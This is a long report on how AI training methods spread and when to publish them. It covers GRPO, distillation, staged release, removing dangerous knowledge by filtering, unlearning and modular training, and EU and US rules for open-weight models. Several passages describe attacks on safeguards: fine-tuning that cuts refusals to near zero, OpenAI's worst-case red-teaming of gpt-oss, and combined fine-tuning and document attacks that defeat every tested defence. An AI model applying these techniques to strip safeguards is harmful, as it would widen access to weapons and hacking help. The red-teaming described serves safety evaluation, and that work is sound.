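In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 without describing the training method in detail. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training method of R1, a model that did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming.

The method relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had first described in 2024. It works best on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each one a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

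*advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose GRPO scores each right answer 1 and each wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computing because it doesn't need the second large model that an older method used to predict the scores. DeepSeek used GRPO to raise an early version of R1 from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics contest.

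Other groups took up the method within days:

- On 24 January researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that a model with 3 billion parameters had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle, at a cost of under $30.
- On 25 January a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published similar results in mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 problems.
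- On 28 January Hugging Face announced a project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released.
- In March researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University scored 50% on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had scored 47% by applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model.

The ByteDance group's first attempt, which used plain GRPO, scored only 30%. The group had to work out several more techniques, which it then published. A paper can therefore leave out enough detail to delay other groups, though in this case the delay was only about two months.

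These groups could move fast because they started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Some of their gains may have come from Qwen itself. Later in 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random and still raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers.

DeepSeek's decision to publish probably mattered less than the speed of the copying suggests. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had described reinforcement learning with checkable answers in November 2024, and Moonshot published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed its competitors by about four months, and might have delayed them longer if the release of o1 had not shown that the approach worked.

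### Distillation

DeepSeek also showed that a small developer can gain more from a strong model's answers than from its training method. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when fine-tuned on answers written by R1 instead. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised this second method, called distillation, in 2015.

Training a model to reason can take very little data and computing time. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The new model, s1, scored 57% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 45% for an early version of OpenAI's o1, but did worse on science questions.

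Distillation is already widely known, so keeping papers about it secret would achieve little. Developers can protect only the model answers that it relies on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that greater compute should put the leading US companies about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks distillation can bring followers within a few months of the leaders but cannot put them ahead.

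Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But ChinaTalk points out that customers who use a model for programming can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs. A competitor can train on those actions without the reasoning.

### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the best-known safety technique that also made AI products more capable. People choose the better of two answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

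Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of its behavior, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI then applied the technique to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the full-sized model, this last stage of training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's initial training. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it launched later that year.

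Critics argue that the technique sped up the commercial race by turning an awkward text predictor into a product anyone could use. Paul Christiano replied in 2023 that its effect on the pace of AI was modest, because companies had strong reasons to make models follow instructions and would soon have found a way. He also thought researchers needed to try the simple technique before they could work on harder safety problems.

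Christiano's argument seems right about publication. Any company with a language model would have noticed that it ignored instructions, and the remedy was fairly obvious. Without the published research, though, companies might have chosen a remedy that did less to make models refuse harmful requests. Developers can also use the technique to train a model to comply with such requests, since the reward model learns whatever preferences people give it.

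A developer can't tell from a safety label whether a method is safe to publish. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work makes AI more capable, so that companies could limit the compute they spend on it. They found the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect rule and chose to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. That choice makes sense for limiting compute, but applying it to publication would keep a lot of useful safety research from the people who need it.

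### Sorting methods by what they improve

A developer can instead ask what a method improves and who else would want that improvement.

| Method | What it improves | Who might misuse it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Protection of people in the training data | Hardly anyone | Publish |
| Robustness | Resistance to misleading inputs | Operators of surveillance systems that people try to fool | Publish |
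| Filtering out hazardous data | Control over what a model learns | Someone looking for a list of dangerous topics | Publish the method, but not the hazardous examples |
| Efficiency on small devices | Cost of running a finished model | People running a dangerous open-weight model | Publish |
| General training efficiency | Ability gained for a given amount of compute | Any careless developer | Publish ordinary gains, review very large ones |
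| Reinforcement learning for agents | Success at long tasks, including hacking | Developers of agents without safeguards | Review first |

Privacy methods are the easiest to approve for open release. In *differentially private* training, the software limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so the model can't memorise a patient's record. This usually makes the model less capable, so someone trying to build a dangerous model would have little reason to use the method. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained this way and released in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

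Data filtering can mean removing hazardous material, which limits a model, although the effect on dangerous abilities can be hard to preserve. It can also mean selecting the best material, which makes a model more capable and so belongs with general efficiency. In 2024, the DataComp-LM project published a filtered collection of web text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a knowledge test than an earlier open model, with 40% less compute.

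Most methods for running AI on small devices compress a model that has already been trained. One common technique stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. Compression lets a phone translate without an internet connection, but it also lets more people run a dangerous model once its weights are public. Because compression methods are already widely available, the way to address this risk is to be careful about releasing those weights.

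Reinforcement learning for agents deserves the most caution. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same error in predicting text after their initial training, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress sped up by 90% from April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

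The algorithm is often the least sensitive part of a training setup. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, can train a model to solve equations or to write exploits, depending on the tasks and the grader. A developer can usually publish an improvement to GRPO while withholding an environment that rewards successful attacks.

### Staged release and selective secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages in 2019. In February, the company published a paper about the model but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

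The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it did not prevent others from producing a model of this size. In August two graduate students from Brown University published their own replica, which they trained by modifying the code for Grover and using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Staging the release of weights works poorly if the method is public and training is cheap. Replicating a $70 million training run would be much harder.

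In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure habits of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch, because many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent fix. They also asked whether others would have acquired the knowledge anyway, which is a useful question when deciding whether to publish a training method. A university adds little by publishing a method that several companies already know, but a company far ahead of its competitors could give them a real advantage by publishing its methods.

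Anthropic used this reasoning in November 2026, after METR had studied how quickly the company was developing its models. Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the acceleration from the public report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Since both are reasons for secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much the safety concern contributed.

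A company can also publish measurements of its models without revealing how it trained them. OpenAI released figures showing how well its models predict text after their initial training. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Such figures help outsiders follow the pace of progress but do little to help anyone build comparable models.

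### Proposals to restrict algorithmic research

Some researchers want governments to restrict the methods themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and countries would have to ban publishing or teaching the prohibited part of this research. The treaty would allow and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

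The treaty would ban research because the compute needed to train a capable model keeps falling. It would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, partly because that many chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, then after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 20 days. Scher and colleagues also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements about sevenfold, and a similar discovery could come with little warning.

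The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a scenario called *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Cotra supports the idea because everyone could check that companies were following the rules, but admits that it would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the US lead over China.

This plan is safe only if governments can monitor every group of chips large enough to use the published methods. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures undermine this assumption, since smaller groups of chips may already be enough to train a dangerous model. Another forum user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the figures covered most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have needed more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, governments have more time, but each newly published method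 would still shorten it.

Scientists have objected to such restrictions for decades. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, examined fears that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research. The panel concluded that staying ahead through open research would make the country safer than keeping its research secret. It accepted controls only in narrow areas where the knowledge came solely from the United States and countries with equally secure controls. General AI methods do not meet that condition today, because Chinese companies discover and publish many of them. A treaty that included China could meet it, which is one reason Scher and colleagues insist on Chinese participation.

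The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a related objection in 2023, when thousands of people called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He argued that governments should regulate products, not research and development. This approach works well when a product can be withdrawn after it does harm, but less well for open-weight models.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend them as necessary in this case. One precedent they cite is the US export rules that limited the spread of encryption until 1996. That history also supports their critics, because programmers abroad wrote strong encryption anyway, American companies sold weaker versions to foreign customers, and a federal court ruled that computer code is a form of speech.

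Enforcement would be intrusive too. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor their employment, and some organisations would have inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But the Muon optimiser began outside the large laboratories, and AI systems are doing more of the research.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrower approach. If AI automates its own development beyond a danger threshold set in advance, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. Their approach would leave most published research alone, but it depends on choosing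 the threshold well and noticing in time when a company crosses it.

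## Removing dangerous capabilities from general models

If governments leave AI research open, developers will keep publishing general models that can do thousands of harmless things and a few dangerous ones. A model that could translate, write software and draft medical notes but contained no useful information about pandemic viruses would be much safer to publish. The developer has to keep that information out of the model, erase it, or store it in a part that stays private. Training the model to refuse questions about viruses is not enough, because users can undo that by fine-tuning.

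### Leaving hazardous documents out

A language model gets most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict ordinary text. If that text includes no papers on dangerous viruses, the model should learn little about them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with a two-step filter:

1. A program searches each document for technical terms that a language model picked out of 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to matter and go straight into the training data.
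2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

The filter used less than 1% as much compute as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the term search flagged, about 8% of the main dataset, including a lot of harmless science.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter. Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the European Commission's threshold. They then tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxy questions, after discarding those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They discarded these because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance.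 The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

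This attack was still cheap, taking 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more, but they expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxies for the dangerous knowledge. Data is a weaker barrier where the relevant material is already public, as most of it is for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues restored with modest compute.

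Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the right abstract was included with each question. They point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a novice with many papers might need a model to explain them.

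Filtering training data seems to remove dangerous knowledge but not to prevent harmful behaviour. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. A developer who filters out dangerous biology therefore still needs to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

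### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers use *unlearning* to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model they have already trained, when retraining it on filtered data would be too expensive. They collect one set of texts on the dangerous subject and another on other subjects, then train the model to do badly on the first set while keeping its performance on the second. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign probabilities as evenly as possible across the words that could come next in a hazardous text. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal numbers the model produces when it processes such a text.

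In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any fine-tuning, but it soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. A likely reason is that circuit breaking changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. A company that adapted such a model for its own customers could therefore undo the safeguard without meaning to.

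*Tamper-resistant training* prepares a model for such changes. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known version in 2024, but in later tests it resisted real fine-tuning attacks poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Developers can also train only against the attacks they think of. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attack needs.

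Combining methods helps somewhat. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models mostly failed to answer hazardous questions even when given the abstract. No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The researchers also trained the models on false biology, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them.

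### Training in separable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to give a virology laboratory a fuller version has to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from one training run. The researchers, most of them at the technology company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works as follows:

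1. The developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the network for every dangerous subject.
2. On general text, the training software adjusts the main weights as usual. It sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the main weights learn to work with or without it.
3. On virology text, the software runs the main weights and the virology module together. It always adjusts the module but adjusts the main weights only some of the time, so most of the new knowledge collects in the module.
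4. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given user shouldn't have.

The output of each layer is a sum:

*output = main weights' result + v × virology module's result + c × cybersecurity module's result + …*

Here *v* and *c* are each 1 if the corresponding module is present and 0 if it is not. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* uses four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each subject's module can be on or off, so there are 16 possible versions of the model.

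The researchers measured what a model retained after a deletion by estimating how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well. In a small experiment with children's stories, the GRAM model kept 95% of the training's value on topics whose modules stayed, compared with 96% for separately filtered models. On one deleted topic, GRAM kept 61% and filtering kept 65%. A model can score this high on a deleted topic because much of what helps to predict a story about aliens, for example, is ordinary English.

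GRAM has a clearer advantage when developers don't know which documents are hazardous. When only half the training data was labelled, the figure for deleted subjects was 60% with GRAM and 85% with filtering. The researchers think that once a module has started to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too.

Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched filtering, and deletion had more effect in the larger models. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of hazardous text, roughly 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do, and they don't know how much of the separation would remain after a developer trains the model to be a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is not sure it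 ever will.

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. For a developer that only wants to publish one safe model, GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it works better when labels are missing. GRAM is more useful to a company that wants to sell the full model to vetted customers and publish a version without the dangerous capabilities. That company would have to delete the modules from the public files, since users could turn a disabled module back on. It would also have to guard the deleted modules closely, because people could add a leaked module back to the published model. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes.

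### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The models in these experiments were too weak to help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI tested a much stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing its weights in August 2025. Developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

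The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to cut refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version for biology, with access to the web, and another for hacking. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

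| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level contest problems, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the others; about level on outside tests | Level or behind on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Ahead on most tests, usually by a little | Not compared |

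Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not advance them much. If anything, they overstated the addition, because they gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but tested rival open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, largely as released. They also raised the problem that the baseline for such comparisons rises over time.

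This is a much better test than counting refusals, and Thinking Machines later fine-tuned Inkling for a similar purpose. The researchers acknowledge that it can still underestimate what an attacker could do. Their training data was fairly small, other software for running the model might have got better results from it, and they did not try adding back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

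One result was discouraging for filtering. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it used its standard filter for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Halving a dataset doesn't necessarily remove a subject from it, since if ten papers contain the same fact, some of them will probably remain. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on how developers filter the data, and complain that developers often don't report how much they removed.

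### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biological knowledge may be separable from general intelligence because much of it is particular experimental findings, such as which conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from specific documents and can't easily guess them. A developer can leave those documents out of the training data and still train a model that reasons well about most other things.

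Hacking depends heavily on programming skill. To find a flaw, a model has to read a program, work out what it does and identify where it could go wrong, which is also how it fixes an ordinary bug. Removing this skill would make the model a poor programming assistant. A filter could remove published exploits and hacking tutorials from the training data, but a model that programs well can work out a great deal without them.

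OpenAI's test supports this view. The hacking version of gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These faults have little to do with security, and developers are trying to correct them so that their models can do office work and write software. A model without them will probably also be better at hacking.

GRAM's cybersecurity module shows how hard it is to define what to remove. The module learned from academic papers on computer security, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the deletion made the model any worse at breaking into computers.

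Developers can at least avoid training a model specifically for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 special training for security work, then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Without that training, the model would presumably have been worse at hacking, though still far from harmless.

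### What open-weight models can already do

Outsiders could detect no sign that dangerous capabilities had been removed from GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. In the SaferAI test, it refused nothing and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model. The biology result suggests that Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, either had not tried to remove dangerous capabilities or had not succeeded, even in a field where removal looks feasible.

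Two government bodies reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. AISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full-length attempt cost about $46. Eleven months earlier, gpt-oss had failed to complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it shows how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date.

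*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not achieve full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Nobody had removed any capabilities from Kimi K3. It failed because it was not good enough yet, so the next version may well succeed.

### Whether reasoning can rebuild missing knowledge

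A strong model might work out the knowledge its developer removed. Thinking Machines raises this objection to its own proposal, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which models combined hints from many training documents to infer facts that no single document stated. A filter that judges one document at a time would miss such hints.

Filters also miss some hazardous documents. If one token in 10,000 of a 15-trillion-token dataset concerns dangerous virology, and a filter catches 99% of those tokens, 15 million remain, roughly the length of 2,000 scientific papers. A small model might learn little from them, but larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters.

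The evidence so far is mixed. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, filtering had more effect as models grew, contrary to the objection. But their largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and neither their models nor those in *Deep Ignorance* were trained in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 models got far in protein design without the training a specialist model receives, though their training data presumably included plenty about proteins.

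Reasoning probably can't replace all the knowledge of biology that filtering removes. If a procedure works only under certain conditions and no document available to the model gives them, even a very capable model can only suggest experiments. Someone with a laboratory could run those experiments but a novice could not, so filtering may hinder novices more than trained biologists, at least until automated laboratories are easy to use. Filtering will be less effective if models can search the web or keep learning from what they read after release.

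### What a developer would have to prove

Before calling a filtered model low-risk, a developer would need to show that the filter made a difference. The clearest way is to train an otherwise identical model without the filter and compare the two. For a frontier model, that would double the cost of training, but the developer could instead train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and check whether the difference grows or shrinks with model size. The developer should also report what the filter removed and how much it missed.

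The developer would then have to attack the model with a serious attacker's budget. A graph of how much ability returns for each amount of money and data is more useful than a statement that the model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attackers should be able to supply documents, use web search and fine-tune the model together, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. They should also pair the model with an unfiltered one such as GLM-5.2, which could provide the missing facts while the stronger model did the planning.

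A model may fail a quiz and still be a useful assistant, so the developer would need to run a trial with novices, like the one the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which the comparison group had only textbooks and a search engine. If the two groups did about equally well, the model would add little even to what people could do before modern AI. The developer would have to repeat the trial as attack methods improved.

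For biology, a developer could plausibly assemble this evidence within a few years, though nobody has yet done so for a strong reasoning model. For hacking, no removal method exists that would leave the model good at programming. A developer that wants to publish a strong coding model has to argue that defenders will benefit more than attackers, or restrict who can use it. The general models most likely to pass for both biology and hacking write and translate well but program badly, and companies have little commercial reason to build them.

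## Laws, funding and release rules that favour low-risk openness

It is rarely possible to prove that publishing a strong general model is either safe or dangerous, so whether it can be published depends on who has to supply the proof. Governments can let developers publish anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous, or keep powerful models closed until their developers show that the models are safe.

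### The dispute over the default

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for permitting powerful open models by default. Governments would restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that they could not reduce more cheaply in some other way. There is often another way, because criminals need more than a model. Banks can block a fraudster's payments, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous DNA. If governments restrict models on weak evidence, businesses and public agencies will have to rent AI that they cannot inspect or adapt from a few large companies.

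The commentary adds that precautionary rules burden open developers most, because they can't monitor users or suspend accounts. A law that requires monitoring therefore comes close to banning open release.

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiered release, which lets developers release models more openly as they demonstrate more safety. Government safety institutes would set thresholds for specific dangers, and developers could publish any model below them. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, vetted researchers could download it through a process like the one for getting medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting its weights.

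Özcan and colleagues' best argument is that if governments wait for evidence of harm, it will arrive after people have copied the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

The two proposals are closer than they look. AI Frontiers would accept a law requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release and document their decision. Özcan and colleagues expect most systems to stay open. But if the tests are inconclusive, AI Frontiers would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would make it wait.

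Delaying the release of most models until they had been reviewed would be wasteful. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. At ten hours each, reviewing them all would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Most of that time would be spent on minor variants of the same few models.

The case for waiting is stronger for the most capable general models, because a review costs little compared with training and a mistaken release can't be undone. AI Frontiers also relied on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is hard to defend for hacking after the Firefox attacks of October 2026. It makes sense to release narrow or weak models by default and hold strong general ones for review, but someone then has to decide where to draw the line.

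### The European Union's exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, a model provider's obligations depend partly on the model's licence and partly on the compute used to train it. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from this if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

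The exemption does not cover models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A voluntary code of practice helps providers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that for open-weight models, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release.

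Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That makes it a general-purpose model but leaves it below the systemic-risk threshold. Its permissive licence qualifies for the exemption, which it would have lost if training had used 60% more compute.

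Many models that people call open don't qualify as open under the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, require companies with very many users to ask for permission.

The EU AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they serve a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applications, or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Someone who publishes a smaller artefact, such as a benchmark or a weather model, will usually have no duties under the Act.

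The 2026 amendment mainly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added the ban on nudification apps. That ban also applies to free software, because the open-source exemption never covered prohibited uses. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not change the exemption for open general-purpose models.

### California and Congress

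California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether open or closed. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. Universities and small companies that publish classifiers or datasets are far below both thresholds.

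Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The law he signed a year later also uses compute to decide which models it covers, so it doesn't cover biological design tools, the best example of the models he was worried about.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, uses the same compute threshold. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A licensed outside organisation would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

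Under the bill, publishing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment. When developers judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, they could disregard information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a general AI model. This comes close to measuring risk against a fixed baseline, because a developer could not disregard dangerous information just because a rival's open model also provides it.

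Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, which is a weakness because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability.

Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Trump administration has been trying to limit state rules. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force for lawsuits over AI (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026).

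AI Frontiers objects to exempting models below a compute threshold because this creates a "regulatory cliff", where slightly more training exposes a developer to uncertain legal liability. The objection is fair for companies near the threshold, but it matters little to makers of narrow models and small tools, who need a rule they can check quickly.

### US policy from 2024 to 2026

The US government's view of open-weight models has become more favourable since 2024. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it, and did not rule out later restrictions. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, left the decision to publish with developers, and proposed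 to help start-ups and academics get computing power.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a classified test of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer these models for government examination before release, but the order does not require them to get a licence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the order should apply only to models that are a large step up in hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

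White House officials told companies on 4 August that the resulting framework leaves out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") reports that American open-weight models are also exempt, although the government might review them later if their abilities jump. The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check the exemption's wording.

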